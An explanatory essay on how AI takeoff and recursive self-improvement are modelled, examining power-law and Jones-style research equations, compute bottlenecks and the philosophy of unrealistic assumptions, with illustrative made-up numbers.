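# Simplifying assumptions in theories of AI takeoff and capability growth

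## What a takeoff model is and what it leaves out

*Takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level capability to far beyond it. The term also refers to the speed and shape of that change. A takeoff might last weeks or decades, and progress might be steady or keep accelerating. The speed matters because a fast takeoff would leave little time for safety research, company policy and legislation.

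Nobody has observed a takeoff, so researchers reason about it with models. A typical takeoff model uses one or a few equations to relate how capable AI systems are to how quickly they improve. Researchers build these models on *idealizations*, which are assumptions they know to be false of real AI development, such as a fixed supply of computer chips. Idealizations are common in physics and economics, and a model without any would be as hard to understand as the world. Some are harmless, but others produce the conclusion that readers take from the model.

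### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the best-known argument for a fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

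Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but they don't specify how much better or how long the design takes, so they don't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before (5%, then 2.5%). The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be more than about 21% more capable than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if some other input to research limits progress.

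*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is now the usual name for AI contributing to the research that produces more capable AI, whether or not humans still take part. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term this broadly, including both AI systems that improve their own files and those that build entirely new systems, whether the gains quickly fizzle out or explode. Other writers reserve the term for AI research fully automated by AI. The broad sense is practical because it separates RSI, which is already happening as AI systems help write the code of new ones, from an explosion, which remains an open question.

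### The power-law model

To get from Good's words to a prediction, a theorist has to say how strongly today's capability raises the rate of improvement. A common way to do so is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which A increases, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability affects its own rate of improvement. If A rises by 1%, dA/dt rises by about r%. This makes r an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with other inputs held fixed.

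When r is 0, capability has no effect on the rate of improvement, and A grows linearly. When r is between 0 and 1, the rate of improvement rises less than proportionally with capability, so growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls *singular growth*.

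A worked example, with k equal to 1 per year and A starting at 1, shows how much depends on r. Both values are made up to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for real AI.

| Exponent | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 | about 22,000 |
| r = 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

The split comes from how the doubling time changes as A grows. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. With r = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. With r = 1.1, the first doubling takes 0.67 years and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly ten years. For any r above 1, the blow-up date is A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. With the same k and A₀, the blow-up comes at year 5 if r = 1.2 and at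 year 100 if r = 1.01.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He treats the blow-up date as a time before which some factor missing from the equation must make growth depart from the curve. The curve may still describe growth for a long time before that, much as an exponential curve describes a growing population until the population runs short of room.

A more practical worry is that if r is anywhere near 1, early data will hardly show which row of the table matches the real world. After one year (the first column), the highest and lowest levels differ by only about a tenth, yet nine years later one of them is infinite. As Ord points out, measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

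### Where the exponent comes from

The power law by itself gives no reason to expect one value of r over another. Several recent models derive r from the economics of innovation, starting from an equation for research by Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones was trying to explain growth in industrialized economies, and the researchers he had in mind were people. In Ord's notation the equation is

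dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If two teams make the same discovery, only one of them adds anything. Jones and Vollrath's textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* compares this to traffic, where each driver slows the others a little without taking that into account. If λ were 0.5, a country would need four times as many researchers to double its output of ideas.

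The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Old ideas also help researchers find new ones, as calculus and the laser did, and β gives the net result of the two effects. When β is 0, a researcher's output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. When β is between 0 and 1, output still rises with the stock, but less than proportionally. When β is 1, the two effects cancel. Jones and Vollrath illustrate this case with a fixed research force that produces 100 new ideas in every period. Because 100 is a shrinking fraction of the accumulated stock, the growth rate falls towards zero. When β is above 1, each researcher finds fewer new ideas in absolute terms as the stock grows.

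Economists have good reason to think β is above 0. An earlier model by Paul Romer in effect set it to 0, which implies that the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of researchers. But the number of researchers increased enormously over the twentieth century, while the American growth rate stayed very close to 1.8% a year, a figure Jones and Vollrath note. Computer chips show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), summarizing a study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, reports that doubling the transistor density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

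The size of β is disputed. Klüppel and Knott's *Are ideas being fished out?* found that, among American firms, the production of new knowledge rises with the stock of existing knowledge. In Jones's equation, this is evidence against a β above 1, but it is compatible with a β between 0 and 1, where growth still slows unless research effort keeps increasing.

With human researchers, the equation gives no explosion. If L is constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1. If L grows at n per cent a year, technology growth settles at λn/β per cent a year. Jones (1998) concludes in *Growth* that exponential growth cannot be sustained in models of this class without population growth.

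AI changes the supply of researchers. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let C be the amount of compute, or computing power, that runs them. Let A now stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research work that one unit of compute delivers. Then the total research labour is L = CA. This counts only AI labour and ignores whatever people still contribute. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

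dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, δC^λ is a constant that takes the place of k, so the equation has the form of the power law, with r = 1 + λ − β. Unlike in Jones's economy, a gain in efficiency not only adds to the stock of ideas but also lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. Growth becomes singular whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The value of β is disputed, and a small difference in it can change the outcome greatly. If λ = 0.6 in the made-up example, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.1 and an infinite level in year ten, while a β of 0.7 gives r = 0.9 and a level of 1,024 in the same year.

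Attempts to determine which side of the line real AI development is on are tentative. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. They calculate that each one-point gain would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself without growth in outside inputs. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived, with evidence that this figure has been rising.

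### What the equation ignores

The derivation is only a few lines long because it leaves out a great deal, and most takeoff models leave out at least some of the same things.

A is a single number, whereas real AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and they consider whether the narrow ones might accelerate alone. In the version with L = CA, a rise in A increases the number of researchers but not their intelligence, which is why Ord describes the result as a labour explosion. Theorists accept these simplifications because a feedback equation is easiest to solve with a single quantity feeding back on itself, and because efficiency is much easier to define than intelligence.

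The model also has only one agent. All the AI labour works on one project, with no rival companies or governments and no conflict between copies of a system. This simplification lets a theorist study the returns to research without also modelling competition, secrecy and bargaining.

The model holds compute, C, fixed to isolate the question of whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. In practice, companies keep buying chips and AI may help to design better ones, and this growth in compute would speed progress up. The equation also counts chips only as places to run AI researchers, but AI companies use a large part of their compute for experiments, and a shortage of compute for these would slow progress down.

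The exponents λ and β stay constant in the model, even after a millionfold improvement. The economics of research doesn't require this. Jones, in his 2004 chapter, introduces the power function with the words "to simplify further", and Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption of constant exponents altogether. The assumption is attractive because it gives an equation that can be solved by hand, with only one number, r, to estimate from data.

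Finally, feedback in the model is instant. An improvement in A speeds up research immediately, whereas a real improvement must go through design, training and testing before the next system can use it. Ord calls the time one trip round this loop takes the *generation time*. Theorists leave out this delay because differential equations are the standard tool for feedback, and a smooth curve approximates a series of steps well when the steps are short.

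A false assumption can invalidate one of a model's conclusions without affecting another. In the made-up example with r = 1.1, A becomes infinite in year ten. If r instead drops to 0.9 when A reaches 1,024 in year five, with no sudden jump in the rate of improvement, A is about one million in year ten. The prediction of infinity is then wrong, but the prediction that capability will grow more than a thousandfold in a decade still holds. If r stays at 1.1 but the true value of k is 2 a year, A still becomes infinite, but in year five.

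A theorist who leaves a factor out of a takeoff model may mean that the factor makes no difference, that the model applies only under certain conditions, or that a later version will correct the omission. Anyone who wants to rely on the model needs to know which of its false assumptions undermine the conclusion, and how to tell.

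## Working out what kind of claim a false assumption makes

Economic models often assume that buyers are perfectly informed, that firms calculate their best price exactly, or that a country has no foreign trade. Economists have argued for decades about when such false assumptions do harm. Several takeoff models come from economics, and the distinctions that economists and philosophers drew in that debate apply to these models with little change.

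### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman answered critics who rejected standard economic theory because businessmen do not behave as it describes. The theory treats a firm as if it knew its cost and demand curves and used them to maximize its expected return, but a real businessman may well report that he simply charges average cost. Friedman thought such reports irrelevant because he held that the only test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. He even claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a lot with a little and so has to leave out nearly all the circumstances of any actual case.

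Friedman's main illustration is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman calls it foolish to ask in isolation whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to work, since nothing about the number itself makes it large or small. The formula gives very nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but is far off for a feather. It is also noticeably wrong for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball stops accelerating well before it lands. We can only tell whether the air matters by comparing the formula with actual falls.

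Friedman offers two standards for judging whether a theory's error is too large: the accuracy of a rival theory, and the resources a more accurate one would require. Showing only that an assumption is false therefore achieves little. A critic also needs evidence that a theory without the assumption predicts better over as wide a range of cases.

### Musgrave's reply

In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, the philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. A *negligibility assumption* is the claim that a left-out factor changes the conclusion too little to matter for the stated purpose. A *domain assumption* is the claim that a theory applies only where some condition holds. What Musgrave called a heuristic assumption is better named an *early-step assumption*, since it is a false assumption in a first version of a model that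 a later version relaxes. Musgrave held that Friedman's slogan is false of all three types.

Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, recounts Musgrave's example of an economist who writes "assume that the budget is balanced". The economist may mean that a deficit would make no detectable difference to the result, that the result holds only for governments with balanced budgets, or that the theory will take account of deficits later. Suppose the government runs a large deficit. If the economist meant that deficits are negligible, the theory should still work, and the economist was wrong if it doesn't. If the economist meant to limit the theory to balanced budgets, it doesn't cover this government. If the economist planned to add deficits later, the economist hasn't yet claimed anything about them.

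Friedman himself restates the law of falling bodies without assuming a vacuum. He says that, over a wide range of circumstances, air pressure, the shape of the body and how it is released have no appreciable effect on how far it falls. This is a negligibility assumption, and it is true for a compact ball dropped from a roof. The theory requires only that the air make little difference, which is a factual matter, so it doesn't depend on an unrealistic vacuum. Restricting the formula to compact objects and moderate heights would be a domain assumption, and Friedman accepts that theorists use assumptions this way too.

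For domain assumptions, the slogan is backwards. If the assumed condition rarely holds, researchers have few cases in which to test the theory. Caamaño Alegre quotes Musgrave's conclusion that the theory is then less significant. For example, a law of falling bodies that applied only in a vacuum would be of little use for predicting how objects fall through air.

An assumption can also change type while its wording stays the same. Newton at first ignored the gravitational pull of the planets on one another because he thought it was too small to matter. As Caamaño Alegre relates, astronomers' observations then became more precise, and the same simplification became an early step towards a theory of perturbations that included those pulls. The change did no harm in Newton's case because the later theory was actually developed. Musgrave conjectured that authors often respond to criticism by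 moving from a negligibility assumption to a domain assumption and then to a heuristic one, without anybody noticing. Each move weakens what the theory implies about the real world, but readers may go on quoting the original conclusion.

### One sentence, several claims

In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth* (2000), the philosopher Uskali Mäki accepted most of Musgrave's reply but made an exception for early-step assumptions. His reasons are clearest in a later paper. *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* starts from a sentence found in many macroeconomic models, "The economy is closed", meaning that it has no exports or imports. This is almost always false of real countries. Mäki suggests reading it instead as a description of the imaginary economy in the model, which the author uses to make a further claim that may well be true. A critic should find out what that further claim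 is before calling the model false.

On the negligibility reading, the claim is that the effects of foreign trade are too small or irrelevant to matter for the modeller's purposes and audience. Whether this is true depends partly on the economy and partly on what people want from the model. Mäki points out that if central bankers want to forecast inflation to a certain accuracy, the claim is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, whose economy depends more on trade. For the United States, the claim is more likely to be true the less accuracy the bankers need. On the domain reading, which he calls an applicability assumption, the claim is that the model applies only to economies with little or no foreign trade.

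Early-step claims are about modelling. If a textbook assumes a closed economy in its early chapters and an open one in its later chapters, then the closed economy was an early step. A *tractability assumption* is one that theorists make because a problem would be impossible or much harder to solve without it. For example, leaving out trade simplifies the algebra. Both claims are easy to confirm, but they would be just as true if the country lived entirely by trade, so they are no evidence that trade doesn't matter. This is why Mäki holds that neither can justify the false assumption by itself. He puts them alongside other truths of the same sort, such as that closed economies are good for teaching, or that a journal favours papers about them.

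Simplifying for these reasons is still often sensible. Mäki allows that such claims can contribute to a justification when they are part of a larger account in which many modellers build many models and improve them over time. Building a model without foreign trade may be the best way to reach a later model that includes it. That is a reason to build the first model, but it doesn't yet justify believing its forecasts.

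### Tractability assumptions and early steps

It is disputed whether tractability and early-step assumptions are separate types. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, proposes replacing the early-step type with tractability assumptions. He distinguishes first-order assumptions, which go into the model (for instance "competition is perfect"), from second-order assumptions, which give the reason for making them. The reason may be that departures from the assumption are negligible, that the theory applies only where it holds, or that a problem is otherwise too hard. *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (Hindriks 2006) builds the whole typology on this distinction. "I shall relax it later" seems out of place as a second-order assumption, because it gives no reason for making the first-order one.

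Hindriks's main case is a series of attempts to measure things for which economists have no direct data. Robert Solow wanted to measure productivity growth, the part of a rise in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. His formula needed marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which firms do not report. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, so that he could use the observable price instead. Hindriks notes that Solow regarded the assumption as a drawback of his method.

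The assumption of perfect competition affected the results. Productivity growth, measured in Solow's way, rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall dropped the assumption and argued that at least part of this pattern was an artefact, because Solow's measure had absorbed changes that came from firms charging more than marginal cost. To estimate this mark-up, Hall had to assume that productivity growth was constant apart from random fluctuations. Werner Roeger then removed the need for that assumption by subtracting a second version of Solow's measure, based on prices, from the original, so that productivity growth dropped out of the equation. Roeger's estimates of the mark-up were substantially lower than Hall's. All three economists still assumed constant returns to scale. Hindriks takes the sequence as evidence that economists see removing tractability assumptions as progress because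 the factors those assumptions leave out are often far from negligible.

Mäki replies that an assumption can be one of these types without being the other. A theorist who leaves out a factor to keep the mathematics manageable may later discover that the factor is negligible, and then has no reason to put it back. The assumption was a tractability assumption but never an early step. Conversely, a textbook may leave out foreign trade in its first chapters to help students, even though its author could have solved the version with trade from the start. In Mäki's account, theorists usually relax an assumption because they believe the left-out factor matters, whereas the difficulty of the mathematics explains why somebody made the assumption.

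For judging takeoff models, it seems better to distinguish the types, as Mäki does, because a reader checks them in different ways. The reader can check an early-step claim by looking for the later version, and a tractability claim by trying to solve the model without the assumption. A modeller with a fast computer may find that the assumption is no longer needed to solve the model, even though the model still includes it.

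The typology also classifies claims made by particular people, so the same assumption can fall into different categories depending on who makes it. Hall believed that productivity shocks were an unimportant source of economic fluctuations, so Hindriks classes Hall's assumption of constant productivity growth as a negligibility assumption. An economist who thinks that productivity shocks cause booms and recessions could make the assumption only for tractability, and might refuse to make it at all.

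### Four readings of fixed compute

Training compute is the computing power used to produce new AI systems. The power-law model has only one quantity of compute, C, so in that model "training compute is held fixed" means that C stays constant. All numbers in this example are made up, and k and A both start at 1, as before.

Stated in full as a negligibility assumption, the claim is that growth in training compute during the takeoff changes the conclusion too little to matter for our purpose. Whether this is true depends on how strongly compute affects AI research, how much compute grows, and what the purpose is. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.1. Capability then becomes infinite in year ten if compute is fixed, and about halfway through year six if compute grows by 40% a year. That difference of more than four years is too large to neglect when predicting the date of the takeoff.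 It doesn't affect whether capability growth is singular, because steady growth in compute can't make it singular when r is 1 or less, or prevent it from being singular when r is above 1.

The negligibility claim may be false even for that question. If better AI brings in money for more chips, compute grows because capability does. Suppose β is now 0.7, which makes r equal to 0.9, and each 1% rise in A brings 0.25% more compute. The exponent then rises by 0.6 × 0.25, from 0.9 to 1.05, and growth becomes singular. When the negligibility claim is false, the conclusion may still be right, but the model is no longer a reason to believe it.

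The domain reading is that the model applies only to a takeoff, or a part of one, in which training compute stays constant or nearly so. This claim is true if the model describes such cases well and fails for others. If the model is wrong even when compute is constant, perhaps because the exponents change, then even the restricted conclusion is unsupported. If the model also works when compute is growing, the author has restricted it more than necessary.

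A domain claim can be true whether or not the real world is in the domain. Compute might stay nearly constant because of an international agreement or a break in chip supplies, or because the takeoff is too quick for anyone to build many new data centres. The last possibility can be checked against the model's own results. With k equal to 1 a year and r equal to 1.1, the takeoff lasts ten years, and it is hard to believe that companies would add no chips in that time, so the result puts this case outside the model's domain. With k equal to 20 a year and the same r, the takeoff is over in six months, and constant compute is much easier to believe.

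Read as an early step, the sentence becomes "Training compute is constant in this version of the model and will vary in a later version." If the later version already exists, it makes this claim true, and a reader can look it up. If it doesn't, the author may be predicting that somebody will build it or merely expressing an intention, and Mäki notes that intentions and promises are not true or false in the way that predictions are. If the later version never appears, the early-step claim fails, but this doesn't weaken the first version's conclusion, which the claim never supported. A later version may itself overturn that conclusion. With β at 0.7, for example, growth is singular in the model where compute rises with capability but not in the model with constant compute.

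On the tractability reading, the claim is that holding training compute fixed makes the model solvable, or much easier to solve. Whether this is true depends on the mathematics and the available software. The claim is weak if the alternative is compute that grows by a steady percentage, because the power-law equation can still be solved by hand. It is stronger if compute depends on AI companies' profits and on delays in building chip factories, although even then a computer can often calculate an approximate solution. If the claim is false, the simplification was unnecessary. If it is true, it explains why the author left out growing compute, but not how much the omission distorts the forecast.

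### Questions that reveal the intended reading

Authors rarely write out such sentences in full. You can usually tell which reading applies by asking the author, "What happens to your conclusion if training compute grows tenfold during the takeoff?"

| Author's answer | Reading |
|---|---|
| It stays the same for the purpose I have in mind. | Negligibility |
| The model doesn't cover that case. | Domain |
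| The next version will deal with it. | Early-step |
| I couldn't solve the model with growing compute. | Tractability |

Each answer invites a further question. An author who thinks growth in compute is negligible should be able to name the conclusion and the size of error that would matter. One who restricts the model to constant compute should either have a reason to expect constant compute in the coming years or not forecast them. We can ask an author who promises a later version whether the headline result will survive it, and why. An author who made the assumption to keep the model tractable can explain which approximate methods they tried. Promising a later version or citing tractability leaves the original problem unsolved, so it is fair to ask whether the author also believes that growth in compute is negligible, or that the model's domain includes the real world.

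When the author isn't available, the conclusion is the best guide to what kind of claim an assumption makes. An unconditional forecast of takeoff in a particular year depends on compute staying roughly constant or its growth having a negligible effect, even if the author describes the assumption as a first step. Other papers draw conditional conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, calculated their 15% threshold for research productivity on the condition that outside inputs do not grow. Constant compute is part of that condition, so the fact that companies keep buying chips is an objection only if a reader uses the threshold to forecast what will happen while those purchases continue.

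Comparing different parts of the same paper also helps. The abstract might state an unconditional forecast, the limitations section might restrict the model to constant compute, and the closing section might leave growing compute to future work. This would be Musgrave's unnoticed retreat within a single paper. Assumptions that an author never mentions are even harder to question. Mäki recommends stating idealizations explicitly, so that readers can ask what each one is for.

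### Whether predictive success is enough

A follower of Friedman could reply that this sorting is unnecessary, and that we should compare the model's predictions with what happens and ignore its assumptions. This position is usually called *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are tools for prediction and their truth doesn't matter. It is uncertain whether Friedman himself held it. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki finds Friedman's 1953 essay ambiguous and inconsistent enough to support several positions.

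A takeoff has no track record to compare predictions with, and checking a forecast afterwards doesn't help people who have to prepare, so they have to judge a theory by its assumptions. Thomas Mayer claimed in *The domain of hypotheses and the realism of assumptions* (1999) that economists often pay much attention to how realistic assumptions are when they choose hypotheses, though he thought this hard to document. Hindriks offers Roeger's measurement of mark-ups as a documented case. Roeger could not compare his estimates with the true values. Their statistical significance and their agreement with other studies, including one of the American car industry, were not enough to confirm them, so it mattered more whether his assumptions were true. Takeoff theorists have less evidence to check their estimates against than Roeger did.

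Friedman concedes part of this. He writes that scientists have to judge on the inadequate evidence available when a decisive test is not possible soon. One kind of indirect evidence is the success of the same assumptions elsewhere. A takeoff theorist might argue that the record of Jones's research equation in economics lends some support to its use for AI. That support depends on how similar the two cases are, and Friedman admits that such similarity is hard to judge. Research by millions of copies of an AI system may be rather unlike research by people.

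A stronger answer for the instrumentalist is to test short-range predictions. A model that predicts the level of capability in year ten also predicts it for next year. Friedman counts a claim as a prediction if the theorist did not know whether it was true when making it, so one can also fit a model to data up to a certain date and test it on the years since. These tests are worth running because a model whose forecast for the next twelve months is badly wrong has a problem however plausible its assumptions are, and a critic who only inspects assumptions would miss it.

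Passing is less informative than failing, however. Suppose r is really 0.9, λ is 0.6, and compute grows by 40% a year. A forecaster assumes that compute is fixed and fits the power-law model to early data. The forecaster therefore attributes all the acceleration to AI's effect on its own progress and estimates r at 1.1.

| Made-up example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
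| Forecast: r = 1.1, fixed compute | 2.87 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite |
| Actual: r = 0.9, compute growing 40% a year | 2.86 | 9.0 | 506 | 1.9 million |

The forecast stays within about 3% of the truth for two years, an error that noisy measurements of AI capability could easily hide. By year five it is wrong by a factor of two, and it later predicts singular growth that won't happen.

The forecast would be even less accurate if governments froze compute at the end of year two. The forecaster's model already assumes constant compute, so the freeze would give the forecaster no reason to revise the forecast. In the made-up world, capability in year ten would be about 7,600 instead of 1.9 million. This failure should trouble an instrumentalist, since Friedman wants economics to predict correctly "the consequences of any change in circumstances". Two years of good forecasts under one set of circumstances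 are weak evidence that the model will forecast well under another.

An instrumentalist can respond by looking for more demanding tests, in which the omitted factor varies. If the model predicted progress equally well when compute grew quickly and when it grew slowly, or for companies whose compute grew at very different rates, that would be good evidence for relying on it. It would also be evidence that growth in compute is negligible for the model's purpose, so the instrumentalist would also have tested the assumption.

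## Testing whether a left-out factor is negligible

A modeller can check a negligibility assumption without waiting for a takeoff. The check is to put the left-out factor back into the model and see how far the conclusion moves:

1. Name the conclusion. It might be whether growth accelerates, when capability reaches some level, or by how much capability rises in a given time.
2. Decide how large an error would change what people do with that conclusion.
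3. Put the factor back into the model in as realistic a form as the evidence allows.
4. Compare the two versions.
5. Repeat the comparison over the whole range of conditions for which people use the model.

The first step matters because an omission that is harmless for one conclusion can invalidate another. Anson Ho's *What makes a strong assumption?* (2024) illustrates this with the assumption that people are rational. It is false, but it helps to explain why people buy more of a good when its price falls, and why stock market crashes are so hard to predict. It would be a silly starting point for explaining the biases that behavioural economists study. Ho therefore judges an assumption only relative to what it is used to explain. Similarly, an assumption about compute is strong or weak only relative to a particular claim about takeoff.

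For the second step, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law can tolerate a three-month error in the predicted date of a takeoff, but not a three-year error.

It is easy to forget that a factor that has made little difference so far may matter a great deal over the much larger range a takeoff model covers. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- or threefold a year, while takeoff models describe a world with thousands of times more research labour.

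### Small changes and large ones

The power-law model leaves out the compute that AI companies use for experiments, such as training a small model to test an idea. Anyone who uses it to predict a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips therefore assumes that a growing number of AI researchers can make up for scarce experimental compute, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimizing firm will use about 2% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarce input limits output no matter how plentiful the other is.

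A standard formula for research effort F with a constant σ is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). In this made-up example, the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and only labour grows.

| Labour | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.049 | 1.048 |
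| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 2.0 |

With 10% more labour, the two versions differ by about 0.1% in research effort, and nobody can measure AI research that precisely. With 1,000 times more labour, one version gives about sixteen times as much research effort as the other. Data from small increases in labour therefore cannot show that a compute bottleneck is negligible for large ones.

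Testing a small change in labour mainly measures the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour, which starts at 0.5 in both versions. As labour grows, this elasticity stays at 0.5 if σ is 1, but if σ is 0.5, it falls to 0.33 when labour doubles and to 0.001 when labour increases a thousandfold. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback in AI research could weaken as experimental compute, data or human labour becomes scarce.

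Complements always impose a ceiling, but it may be high. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, research effort can never more than double. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers a milder case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with ρ at −0.2 (σ of about 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster, so a decade's progress would take four months. Somebody studying whether governments will have time to react could treat such a high ceiling as negligible, at least for a while, but somebody studying whether growth can be singular could not.

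### Whether, when and by how much

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put experimental compute into an equation of Jones's type. Their F takes the place of research labour, so that in the notation used so far

dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1−β)

The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, as before, but experimental compute is fixed. Whether growth can become singular then depends on σ.

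- If σ is above 1, growth becomes singular when λ is larger than β, as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is that (1 − γ)λ is larger than β, which is harder to meet.
- If σ is below 1, growth becomes singular only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

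The table uses made-up values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, to show how much the omission matters for each kind of conclusion. The weights are equal again, and in every row A starts at 1 and initially grows at 1 per year.

| Made-up example | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments left out | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite | yes, in year 10 |
| σ = 2 | 2.51 | 55 | 3,969 | yes, in year 20 |
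| σ = 1 | 2.49 | 32 | 243 | no |
| σ = 0.5 | 2.45 | 19 | 65 | no |

Leaving out experimental compute makes a forecast for next year 14% to 17% too high, almost regardless of σ. The omission doesn't change whether growth is predicted to become singular if σ is 2, but it does if σ is 1 or less. Even when σ is 2, the omission is a serious problem for predicting the date of the singularity, because it moves that date ten years earlier.

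In the row for σ = 2, the percentage growth rate falls for almost four years, until A reaches 25, and only then begins to rise. An observer in year three could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the takeoff was coming to an end.

### Estimating returns while compute was growing

To apply the test to real AI research, a modeller needs estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give one set in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where they ask whether AI systems that can do all the work of AI research would accelerate software progress with a fixed stock of hardware.

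Their central quantity is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They call it r, but it corresponds to λ/β, not to the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either can be used to determine whether progress accelerates. In this section, λ/β is the *return to research*. When it is 0.7, each doubling of software takes about 35% longer than the one before.

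Researchers can estimate the return to research from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of roughly 7% a year in American computer science employment and degrees. This gives a return of 4, which they advise treating with great caution. For image recognition, they use the research group Epoch's estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for four other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

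Most of these figures cover only efficiency in training or running algorithms. Eth and Davidson think that including later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools around a model, could raise the return by up to a factor of two, and that including new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is a return of about 1 to 4.

Forethought then considers that this progress took place while computing power was growing. More hardware let researchers run more and larger experiments and look for algorithms that work only at a new scale, where nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. To allow for constant hardware, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. The adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it moves the estimate from almost entirely above 1 to a range that includes values on both sides of 1. By Forethought's own estimate, then, growth in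 compute is not negligible in determining whether software progress would accelerate, though Forethought still considers an explosion fairly likely.

Leaving out the growth of compute biases a forecast in the opposite direction from leaving out its scarcity. A model with a constant stock of chips understates acceleration if companies keep buying more, whereas a model in which research depends on labour alone overstates it, because experiments become scarce relative to researchers. Suppose that labour grows a thousandfold and σ is 0.5, with equal weights as before. A labour-only model gives 1,000 times as much research effort. Adding a fixed supply of experimental compute cuts the increase to a factor of 2.0, or 19.8 if that supply also grows tenfold.

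Criticizing a model for ignoring compute is incomplete without saying whether the omission makes the forecast too high or too low. Eth and Davidson point out that hardware probably won't stay constant, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than their analysis implies. They are right about hardware growth, but scarce compute is still a problem.

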